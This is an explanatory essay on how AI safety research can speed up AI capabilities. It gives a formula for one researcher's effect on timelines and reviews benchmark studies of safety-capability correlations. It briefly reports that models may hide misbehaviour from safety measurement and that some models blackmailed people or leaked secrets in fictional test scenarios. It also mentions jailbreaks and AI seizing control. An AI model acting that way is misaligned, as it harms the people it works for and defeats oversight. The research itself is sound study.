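# Capability externalities of AI alignment work: how far a career in alignment can shorten AI timelines

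## How safety work can make AI more capable

Some AI safety work also makes AI more capable. A method that stops a chatbot from ignoring its instructions makes it safer and also more valuable to customers. Researchers call the second effect a capability externality. People who worry about AI have argued for years over how large it is and whether it is large enough to count against a career in AI safety.

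Capabilities are what an AI system can do across tasks in general, whatever its use. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for machine-learning researchers, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give as examples accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and making a series of decisions in typical environments. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid catastrophic behaviour. Hendrycks and Mazeika list it alongside three other areas of safety research: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting misuse or hidden functions) and systemic safety (reducing risks in the institutions around a system). The broader term "safety work" covers all four areas, any of which can have side effects on capabilities.

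To define the externality, Hendrycks and Mazeika compare three imaginary models. Model A is the starting point, and a researcher wants to improve its score on some measure of safety. Model B has a better score but is otherwise no more capable than A. Model C also has a better score, but its general capabilities have risen too, and that rise is the externality. A more intelligent model may avoid some failures and cause others, so Hendrycks and Mazeika don't call the rise bad in itself. They object that it is hard to tell whether C is safer overall. Their definition covers what a method does to a model, but the debate about careers needs a wider one that includes any gain in general AI capabilities that safety-motivated work causes as a side effect, even through the people the field trained or the interest it attracted.

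AI timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI matches or exceeds people at most important work. Shortening timelines means making that happen sooner. Estimates vary widely. Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Tom Reed in an August 2026 interview that he expects full superintelligence, a higher bar, in roughly two to three years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the path to 2030 uncertain, though it finds current trends consistent with continued improvement. If Irving is right, one month is about a thirtieth of the time left until superintelligence.

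### Why an earlier date worries people

The basic fear is that safety research will not finish in time. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving (2024) described his move from company work to the UK government's AI institute. He wrote that every existing technical approach to safety still had major milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, and that progress on many known problems had been slow. He was hopeful about the approaches, given enough time.

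*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) faster reduces the safety progress made at each level of capability. Much safety research studies current AI systems or uses them as assistants. If developers double their pace, each generation of systems stays in use half as long, so researchers have half as long to learn from it. Competition makes this worse by drawing people and computing power away from safety. Governments are slow as well, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that human and institutional responses may not speed up when AI does.

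### Three routes from safety work to an earlier date

Richard Ngo's essay *What just happened?* (2026) is about the part that alignment researchers played at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. All three are frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general models of their time. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes safety work as making AI more capable through tools, talent and attention.

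Safety research can speed up AI progress by producing methods that make models more useful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Safety researchers helped to develop it before companies built chatbots with it. When a method makes a model follow instructions or fail less often, a company can sell the model for work in which it used to be too unreliable. Sales, and the prospect of more, attract investors, whose money buys chips and staff. The company uses these to run more experiments and larger training runs, so the next advance comes sooner.

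*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a reason to expect the first steps to hold: companies cannot make good use of systems they cannot control, so difficulties with alignment may themselves be a bottleneck to capabilities. Safety work can also improve models more directly, without going through the market. Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, cites critic models, which help people catch another model's mistakes. One such project found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", and cleaner data can make a better model.

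How much of the investment can be credited to a safety method is a separate question. In a comment on Ngo's 2026 essay, the head of Anthropic's team for scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check unaided) agrees that many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults. But he thinks companies still compete mainly on intelligence, with alignment secondary.

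Talent is the second route, and Irving's career is an example. He moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where in 2020 he and a colleague, Jack Rae, began work on Gopher, by Ngo's account DeepMind's first large language model. More typically, someone learns to train and test large models through a course, a fellowship or a first job in safety, and a frontier AI company then hires them. If they join a capabilities team, they contribute to capabilities directly, but the effect is less obvious if they join a safety team. The company needs somebody to make its products reliable, and if the new hire does it, an engineer who would otherwise have had that job can go back to making models more capable.

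Safety work can also speed up AI by drawing attention to AGI from people the field never trains or employs. Anyone who warns that machines may soon outdo people must first persuade the audience that such machines are possible. Some listeners conclude that whoever builds them will be powerful, or that careful people should build them before careless ones do. They start or fund a company, its results alert rivals, and spending rises across the industry. This route is the hardest to verify. According to Ngo, Shane Legg gave talks warning about the risks of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind. His case shows that one person can both fear AGI and work on building it, but he might have done that work without ever hearing a warning.

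### Four questions that the debate runs together

There is little dispute that safety work can make AI more capable. Irving wrote that technical safety work inside AI companies improves safety and also speeds up AI progress, and the Anthropic team leader who replied to Ngo called some acceleration basically inevitable. Some safety work, however, removes capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes machine unlearning, which suppresses what a model can do in chosen high-risk fields but also prevents some legitimate uses.

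A person choosing a job should care whether the work would speed up AI by an hour or a year, but histories rarely give a figure. Ngo's essay argues that the effect was large but doesn't convert it into time, and one sympathetic reader hoped that somebody would redo the accounting "using numbers instead of just vibes".

Replaceability is how much of a person's work someone else would have done anyway, at about the same time. If a safety team publishes a useful training method in January that another group would have published in July, the team has brought the method forward by six months. It has brought powerful AI forward by six months at most, and by less if chips or data were holding progress back. Discounting a project's harm for replaceability is legitimate, but people abuse the argument. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that "it will happen soon enough anyway"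 is easy to assert and hard to refute. Ngo considers the reasoning circular. He expects that the team behind ChatGPT told themselves somebody else would release such a product, when the people most likely to do so were also researchers who professed to care about alignment and reasoned in the same way. If others would have done the harmful part of a project, they might also have done the helpful part, so an honest estimate discounts the benefit as well as the harm.

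There are reasons both for and against delaying AGI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that never building AGI would be perfectly safe but would forgo higher living standards and new knowledge. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that a year's delay might lower the total risk to humanity, but that a delay of centuries probably would not, because returns to alignment research would shrink while other dangerous technologies kept arriving. Another reason against delay is overhang, unused potential that lets progress jump later if something holds it back now. A reason for delay is serial time, the calendar time that a problem needs however many people work on it.

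*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argues that "individual withdrawal", in which people stay out of AI work or leave alignment research unpublished for fear of hastening AI, is nearly always counterproductive. One can accept that and still believe that alignment work hastens AI, provided the effect is small or the safety gained is worth more. Irving thought the arguments for safety work in companies were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". Ngo, the harshest critic of the three, says he is not confident that acceleration has been bad for the world. He objects that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they promise should not have great power. Replying that earlier AI may be good does not answer this objection.

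Many safety researchers answer the worry with differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. On this view, the order in which technologies arrive matters as well as the speed, because it is better to have a defence before the attack it is meant to stop. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes the full version, in which governments and companies might delay advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology while funding research on AI safety and biosafety, though they would find this hard to coordinate. A single researcher can follow a modest version by choosing projects that add more to safety than to capabilities, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call improving the safety-capabilities ratio. Such a project may still make advanced AI arrive sooner, so the principle does not settle whether earlier is worse. The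 principle is also hard to apply. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* observes that safety is harder to measure than capabilities, partly because AI systems may hide misbehaviour, and Ngo warns that there are so many possible futures that a motivated person can always find one in which their preferred project helps.

### The disputed border

Safety work often can't be told apart from capabilities work. Making a model more truthful, for example, seems like safety research, but it can also make the model more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika break truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A more accurate model gets more answers right, which is a gain in general capabilities. A better calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it reports 70 per cent confidence. A more honest model asserts only what it holds to be true. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise people who want a clear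 gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty, but a team could improve accuracy alone and correctly report that its model tells fewer falsehoods.

Automated alignment research is a newer and harder case. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from Anthropic, notes that frontier models already help develop their successors and examines whether they can give alignment researchers the same help. Ngo replies that making a model better at alignment research is extremely similar to making it better at capabilities research. He thinks such a programme could easily have invented reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, if it had existed a few years earlier. The Anthropic team leader defends the work as part of a plan in which each generation of AI must refrain from seizing control and be useful enough to help make the next generation safe. If that plan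 has any chance of working, small gains in a model's usefulness for safety research matter a good deal. The disagreement depends on whether skill at alignment research can grow faster than skill at AI research in general, and neither man offers a measurement.

Cases like these led Ngo, in *Defining alignment research*, to doubt that anyone can sort research by its effects, because discoveries have unforeseen uses and researchers who disagree about the danger also disagree about which effects are good. He proposed sorting it by approach instead. Research counts as alignment the more it focuses on a model's worst behaviour rather than its average performance, and the more it tries to understand the model's internal reasoning rather than its outward conduct. He put RLHF and scalable oversight in the middle of this spectrum. Two years later, in *What just happened?*, he gave up on "alignment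 research" as a label. That seems to go too far for measuring a side effect, since unlearning and a larger training run are still plainly different. But much research falls between such clear cases, and any estimate of the externality depends on how much of it one counts as safety work.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Five kinds of evidence bear on the size of the effect. Calculations can show what order of magnitude is plausible for one person, given assumptions about the size of the field and the share of safety work that spills over. Benchmark statistics can show whether models that score higher on a safety test are simply the more capable ones, but not whether safety work shortened timelines. Histories of particular techniques can trace the steps from a safety paper to a product, but can't show what would have happened without the paper. Company histories and career records can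 show where people who were drawn to safety ended up working, which is the most direct evidence of how safety work affects the flow of talent and attention. Experts can weigh all of this together, and their judgement is almost the only evidence on whether shorter timelines are worse, but many of them have built their careers on their answer to that question.

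## Calculating how far one person can move the date

A simple model can show whether one person's effect on AI timelines is more likely to be minutes or months, and which assumptions most affect the answer. Its round numbers are illustrative, and it can't show how much any real safety researcher has sped up AI. It covers only a person's own research, so any effect they have by training colleagues or attracting investors would need to be added.

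### Building the formula

Research labour is the combined work of everyone who is trying to make AI more capable. More labour speeds up progress, but usually less than proportionally, because people duplicate one another's work and queue for the same computers. A simple model of this makes the rate of progress proportional to labour raised to the power a. Doubling labour then doubles the rate if a is 1, but multiplies it by the square root of two, an increase of about 41 per cent, if a is 0.5.

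Economists call such an exponent an elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) defines it as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay the same. When *a* is 0.5, one per cent more labour makes progress about half a per cent faster.

If one average researcher joins a workforce of N people, labour rises by a fraction 1/N, so the pace rises by a/N. Over T days of work, the field makes extra progress that would normally take T × a / N days, and the next milestones arrive that much sooner. If N is 10,000, T is 1,000 days and a is 0.5, the gain is 0.05 days, or 72 minutes.

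That figure is for someone who works only on capabilities and does what nobody else would have done. To adapt it to a safety researcher, multiply by the spillover share, s, which is the fraction of their safety work that also advances capabilities. It runs from 0 to 1, and a full-time capabilities job has an s of 1. Then multiply by q, the person's productivity relative to the average, so that someone with a q of 20 gets as much done as twenty average researchers. Finally, multiply by 1 − r to take off replaceability, r, which also runs from 0 to 1. The result is:

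**days moved ≈ T × a × s × q × (1 − r) / N**

### A worked example

A thousand days is about 2.7 years, within the two to three years that Irving expects before superintelligence. Suppose an average researcher (q = 1) takes a safety job today and stays in it until then. A tenth of their work spills over (s = 0.1), and others would have done half of that tenth (r = 0.5). With a = 0.5 and N = 10,000, the formula gives 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 / 10,000 = 0.0025 days, or about 4 minutes.

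If the safety researcher is twenty times as productive as the average (q = 20), they move the date by 72 minutes. An average researcher who works on capabilities full time moves it by 36 minutes, and one with a q of 20 moves it by 12 hours. On these numbers, an outstanding safety researcher speeds up AI twice as much as an average capabilities researcher, even though nine-tenths of the safety researcher's work has no effect on capabilities.

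A field of a thousand average safety researchers would bring the date forward by two and a half days. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much their work improves safety, which the formula does not include.

### Whom to count

A workforce of 10,000 is a guess, and a better figure depends on who is counted. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* puts the workforce of each major American frontier company in the single-digit thousands. Five companies with 5,000 people each would employ 25,000. Not all of those people are researchers, since some work in sales or law, but a full count would also include researchers at Chinese companies and university laboratories. Any count also goes out of date quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and they warn that total staff is a poor guide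 to the number of researchers.

A much wider definition would include all AI researchers. *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on how scientists use Claude, puts AI and machine-learning researchers at 1.2 per cent of the world's researchers. If there are about ten million researchers in the world, that makes 120,000 people. Most of them have little influence on the most capable models, so 25,000 is probably a better value for N.

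| Who | N = 10,000 | N = 25,000 | N = 120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety researcher (s = 0.1, q = 1) | 4 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Outstanding safety researcher (s = 0.1, q = 20) | 72 minutes | 29 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Average capabilities researcher (s = 1, q = 1) | 36 minutes | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Outstanding capabilities researcher (s = 1, q = 20) | 12 hours | 4.8 hours | 1 hour |

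Safety researchers are harder to count, since many work inside the same companies. Anthropic's division of its computing power gives a rough idea of their share of the staff. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. Six per cent of a staff of 5,000 would be 300 people. The true share of staff could well be higher because, as the company pointed out, safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model.

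The formula multiplies its terms, so doubling s has the same effect as doubling T, but some terms are easier to misjudge than others. T is unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of three or four. The choice between a narrow and a wide N changes the answer by a factor of twelve, and raising r from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the answer to a tenth. The largest uncertainties are in s and q. The value of s might be 0.01 for someone who studies how to detect misuse and 0.5 for someone who teaches chatbots to follow instructions, and q might be anywhere from a tenth to twenty or more. A person starting out is also least able to judge these two, because s depends on what others later do with the work and q depends on how good the person turns out to be.

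### More people, same computers

The value of 0.5 for the exponent a looks too high. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model AI progress with two inputs to research, people's thinking and computing power for experiments. If only the first grows, each addition achieves less than the last. They also allow for a "stepping on toes" effect, where some effort is lost when more people work on the same problems at once. And they assume that only half of recent AI progress came from better software (algorithms, data and ways of using a finished model), and the other half from using more computing power, which an extra researcher does not supply.

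Company spending gives a rough value for *a*. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if a company chooses its inputs to minimize cost, the elasticity of its research effort with respect to an input equals that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Since half of progress comes from software, *a* would be about a third of a half, or 0.17, and lower still if researchers duplicate one another's work.

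Interviews with AI researchers also suggest that adding labour speeds up progress less than proportionally. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies considered a scenario in which thirty AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking thirty times as fast, while computing power for experiments kept growing at its recent rate. This would multiply the company's mental labour by 900, but the researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast. Most of them named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for computers, so more thinking would not help enormously.

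If 900 times the labour only doubles the pace, a is about 0.1, and if it makes the pace twenty times as fast, a is about 0.44. Both values are averages over the whole increase in labour, and the first few extra researchers would probably achieve more than the average because computers would be less scarce. But a mind that works thirty times as fast is more useful than thirty people who have to coordinate, so the exercise may overstate the effect of ordinary hiring. Forethought also found its five interviewees through professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. Davidson and Houlden, who drew partly on surveys of researchers, chose a median speed-up of 8 for software progress in the same scenario. That implies an exponent of 0.31 for software and about 0.15 for AI progress as a whole.

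So 0.15 is a better guess for a than 0.5, but it is uncertain because we don't yet know whether clever people can find ways around a shortage of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how far people and computing power can replace each other, and they describe it as inconclusive. If a is 0.15 and N is 25,000, the average safety researcher moves the date by about 26 seconds and the outstanding capabilities researcher by less than an hour and a half.

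### Exceptional people and borrowed ideas

An average obscures large differences when a few people or projects produce most of the results. One researcher whom Forethought interviewed thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a small number worth far more than all the rest. Another suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments. If one per cent of researchers had a q of 20, they would do a fifth of the field's work.

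Someone who has no idea how they will compare with others in the field should still use a q of 1 to calculate their expected effect, because the average already includes the small chance of being exceptional. But their most likely effect is well below average, since the expected figure comes mostly from rare cases. The same is probably true of spillovers. Most safety papers may add nothing to capabilities while a few add a lot, so a spillover share of 0.1 could be right for the field as a whole but wrong for almost every project in it. Someone who can already see that their project is unusual, for example because a product team keeps asking about it, should use their own numbers instead of the average.

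Replaceability and the growing difficulty of research, however, both reduce how far one person can move the date. In the model Davidson and Houlden use, improvements get harder to find as software gets better, because researchers have already found the easier ones. Someone who publishes an easy improvement today therefore leaves the next person with a harder problem, which offsets part of the gain.

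The growth of the industry shrinks the gain further. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort roughly triples each year. If the extra people and computers are as productive as the existing ones, an advance that would take the whole field an hour this year would take only about twenty minutes next year. A head start of 4 minutes today therefore shrinks to little more than a minute a year from now and less than half a minute the year after. This is why someone who worked on AI when the field was tiny can move the final date less than the formula suggests using the value of N at that time. Their contribution matters more only if the field would not have grown in the same way without them.

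### Discoveries and investment

A tripling of efficiency in a year amounts to about 110 improvements of one per cent. If 10,000 people each work 2,000 hours a year, each improvement takes about 180,000 hours of work on average. Some take far less. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 steps made the training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that each one per cent improvement took roughly 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

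METR regards its figure as very uncertain, and a trick that works on a small model may be useless on a large one. Yet the gap is more than ten-thousandfold. A person who found a one per cent gain that did carry over to the largest models would add more than three days of software progress. If software is half of all progress, that would put AI as a whole more than a day and a half ahead. The work might take only a few days. Their r would probably be high, since others are likely to soon find an improvement that took one person so little work.

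Discoveries that help other researchers can have an even larger effect. Suppose a safety team invents a tool for finding faults in models, and it makes everyone in the industry one per cent more productive. If another group would have invented it six months later, the industry gets that gain 180 days earlier. With a at 0.5, the date moves by 180 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.9 days, or about 22 hours. That is 360 times the effect of the average safety researcher in the worked example. It does not depend on N, because a larger field has more people using the tool.

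The other way one contribution can have more effect than its share of the labour is by attracting investment. Investment pays for computers as well as people, so it avoids the bottleneck that limits how much an extra researcher can add. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, which depends more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. A product that changes those expectations can therefore have a disproportionately large effect. If it increased the whole industry's research staff and computers by 0.1% each for 1,000 days, the better software alone would bring the date forward by about 12 hours.

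Such a rise would normally have many causes, and one person would be responsible for only part of it. The most debated case is RLHF, and Paul Christiano, one of its developers, has tried to estimate his own effect. No formula can settle a case like that, because the answer depends on when other companies would have released a similar product and how investors would have reacted.

### AI that speeds up AI research

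AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this loop with a reproduction number, similar to the one used for infectious diseases. The number measures the strength of the feedback against the rate at which further progress becomes harder. The effects of small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and die away if it is below 1.

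Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out which side of the line AI is on. They ask when progress would go on accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing, and they multiply three quantities to find out:

- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
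- **The effect of efficiency on capabilities.** They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate this effect at about 6.5.
- **The effect of capabilities on research.** This is the extra research effort that a company gets from one more point on the index, and there is almost no direct evidence on it.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so each extra point would have to add at least 15 per cent to research effort. For a rough comparison, the team uses the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out at 9 per cent a point. That is below the threshold even though the engineers' figure is very likely too high. However, the effect has probably been growing, so this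 average may understate what the latest models add. In a note for METR (2026), two of the team's members call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

If the speed of progress depends only on how good AI already is, four minutes gained today will still be four minutes at the end, even if improvements compound. A contribution that puts the field one day ahead puts it on the same path one day earlier, so every later milestone also arrives one day earlier, however steep the path becomes. The contribution might make AI far more capable on a given date near the end, because a day's progress will have become so large, but it still moves the arrival date by only a day.

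The feedback loop does make the effect much larger when someone's work strengthens the loop. If a method makes AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) more useful for research, it raises the output of every agent that uses it, as the fault-finding tool did for people. In the extreme case, it could raise the reproduction number from just below 1 to just above it. Progress would then speed up instead of slowing down, and the date could move by years.

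The room for this depends on how much research AI already does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means that the model completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that for more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude at least did large parts of the task under close direction, and that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. None of the work measured was fully autonomous. However, these are Anthropic's own measurements, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company built the index from Slack messages and other internal records that outsiders can't check. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. Benzinga's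 *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had made its research twice as fast.

In November, METR published an outside review that Anthropic had invited. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. Using Anthropic's own set of benchmarks, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research (Diario Popular, *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*), and did not think that growth in computing power explained it. This is better evidence than a company's account of itself, but the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check and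 may exaggerate real improvement, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

Automation makes the effect in the formula smaller for an ordinary researcher. If thousands of agents do the work of people, N grows and one person's share of the labour shrinks. For someone who directs a hundred agents, q may grow as well. The people with the most influence are those who work on whatever still holds the agents back. At Anthropic, that was human code review, because Claude was producing more code than people could check, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A safety researcher who built a reliable automatic checker would make the company's code safer and also remove the constraint that was slowing its research.

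## What benchmark statistics show

The spillover share, s, is hard to judge in advance, but benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give some evidence of it. If more capable models nearly always do best on a safety benchmark, a team can raise its safety score just by making a model more capable, and its work may spill over a great deal. If safety scores are unrelated to capability, the team has to raise its score some other way.

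Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this across dozens of models and benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. The title means presenting better capabilities as progress on safety. The chat models they tested, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures describe a generation that newer models have long surpassed.

### From test scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, covering skills such as school maths, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had an average of 0 and the same spread. Otherwise a benchmark on which models differ by fifty points would have counted for more than one on which they differ by five.

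Ren and colleagues then reduced each model's 12 results to a single capabilities score, using the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the results that spreads the models out as much as possible. If models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything, this sum captures most of the differences between them. Here it captured 70.8 per cent of the variance, a measure of how far scores lie from their average.

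In a made-up example, four models take a maths test, a reading test and three safety tests. On each safety test, a higher score means a safer model.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Bias | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −1.6 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| B | 30 | 65 | −0.5 | 45 | 80 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 0.0 | 60 | 50 | 65 |
| D | 90 | 85 | 2.1 | 55 | 70 | 30 |

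When there are two tests and their scores rise together, the first principal component gives both the same weight. Model C is above average at maths and below average at reading, so its score on the component is almost exactly 0. The component captures 93 per cent of the variance because models that score higher on one test mostly score higher on the other.

The last step is a rank correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps. It is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if there is no overall tendency either way. To calculate it for n models, take the difference d between each model's two ranks and use:

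**rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))**

On truthfulness, C and D swap places, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The same formula gives 0 for bias and −1 for flattery, where the most capable model flatters most. Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 0.8 becomes 80 per cent, although a correlation is not a proportion.

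### Results by area

About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to capabilities. The table gives some of the results for chat models.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing users | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Pleasing users | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
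| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Model-written questions | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena were common tests of alignment, in the sense of giving people what they want. MT-Bench uses a language model to grade answers to 80 conversational questions, while Chatbot Arena asks users to vote between answers from two anonymous models. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, and sycophancy is giving whatever answer the user seems to prefer.

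Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 40 per cent as low. As reference points for high correlations, they note that capabilities benchmarks correlate 67.5 per cent with one another on average, and that the SAT and ACT maths tests, used for American college entrance, correlate 81.5 per cent. Comparing the table's figures with the 67.5 per cent slightly overstates how much safety benchmarks resemble capabilities benchmarks, because that average is between single tests, whereas the table compares a single test with a combined score, which is less noisy. The 12 capabilities benchmarks correlate 83 per cent on average with the combined score, partly because it includes them. On this stricter comparison, MT-Bench still looks like an ordinary capabilities test, while Chatbot Arena correlates only as much as the least typical one, a set of hard maths problems.

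Results within one area can depend on which metric researchers use. Calibration looks separate from capabilities when they measure it by RMS calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If they use the Brier score instead, the correlation with accuracy rises from 20.1 to 95.5 per cent. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term shrinks as a model gets more answers right. A developer using the Brier score could therefore report better calibration after training a bigger model, even if the model's confidence matches its accuracy no more closely than before.

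The negative result for sycophancy is more informative than the one for WMDP. WMDP counts correct answers about biological, chemical and cyber weapons against a model, so a model with more general knowledge will almost inevitably score worse. But the definition of sycophancy doesn't imply that more capable models flatter people more.

### From correlation to cause

None of these figures shows that safety research made a model more capable. Ren and colleagues compared finished models, and a larger model with more training data tends to do better on many tests at once. Training compute alone has a 79.8 per cent correlation with MT-Bench scores. The most likely explanation is that greater capability raises the safety score, whereas a capability externality would mean that safety work raises capability. To detect an externality, a researcher would have to test a model's capabilities before and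 after applying a safety method to it.

A low correlation doesn't prove a project harmless either. A tool such as the automatic code checker could speed up research without changing any model's benchmark scores. The statistics also don't measure how much a project shortens AI timelines. A correlation of 78.7 per cent does not mean that s is 0.787, and no formula converts the correlation into days.

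The figures are better evidence about the benefits of safety work than about its harms. If a safety score rises whenever models get bigger, companies will improve it anyway, and a researcher who works on it is easy to replace. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to choose problems that will persist or get worse as models grow. This is good advice even for someone who doesn't care about timelines, provided that the benchmark measures what it is meant to.

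The boundary between high and low correlations is also imprecise. If the 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 33 per cent would be compatible with a true value from about −6 to 64 per cent. They are not independent, since eight belong to one family, Qwen1.5. On one bias test, the correlation was 30.8 per cent among base models (which have not been trained as chatbots) and −37.3 per cent among chat models.

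### Newer models

Later work supports the broad pattern but makes the sorting of individual areas less certain. A general factor still appears in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), where the first principal component of 12 benchmarks accounts for 79.4 per cent of the variance. But the same pattern would appear if several separate abilities were improving together over time, so calling the factor "capability" is partly an interpretation.

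In the widest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capabilities benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, then dropped eight whose scores were unreliable or hardly differed. Like Ren and colleagues, they found that some safety benchmarks correlate with capability. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capabilities tests than with other tests of the same kind, though the correlation with capabilities was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

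Bias looks less separate from capability here than it did in 2024. One reason is that accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias test, correlates more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks the man may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

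They also found that the format of a test can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks that use a language model to grade free-form answers tend to rank models similarly, whatever the benchmarks are meant to measure. So a high correlation between a safety test and a capabilities test may partly reflect a shared grading method.

Small samples have misled researchers as well. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested AI agents from 2024 and 2025. One score was the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised as harmless. Its correlation with a test of general knowledge was 85 per cent among the first nine models, but 16 per cent among 20. There also appeared to be a trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models (a correlation of −64 per cent), but it disappeared among 18 (2 per cent).

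The same team found that more knowledgeable models were better at ordinary tasks but more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour was −44 per cent for 21 models and −16 per cent for 40. Wang and colleagues are independent researchers who describe their work as exploratory, and the uncertainty is large enough that the difference between the two figures may not reflect any real change. Still, their results don't support the idea that models automatically become safer in this way as they become more capable. Nor does *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in fields such as cybersecurity. It reports a correlation of only about 10 per cent between safety and a model's rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

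A benchmark that passes the correlation test doesn't necessarily measure "safety" in general. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' data to compare benchmarks found to be distinct from capabilities. Many of them barely correlate with one another, apart from three jailbreak tests. A model can avoid flattery and still be easy to jailbreak, so improving one of these scores may leave the others unchanged.

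### The dispute over alignment theory

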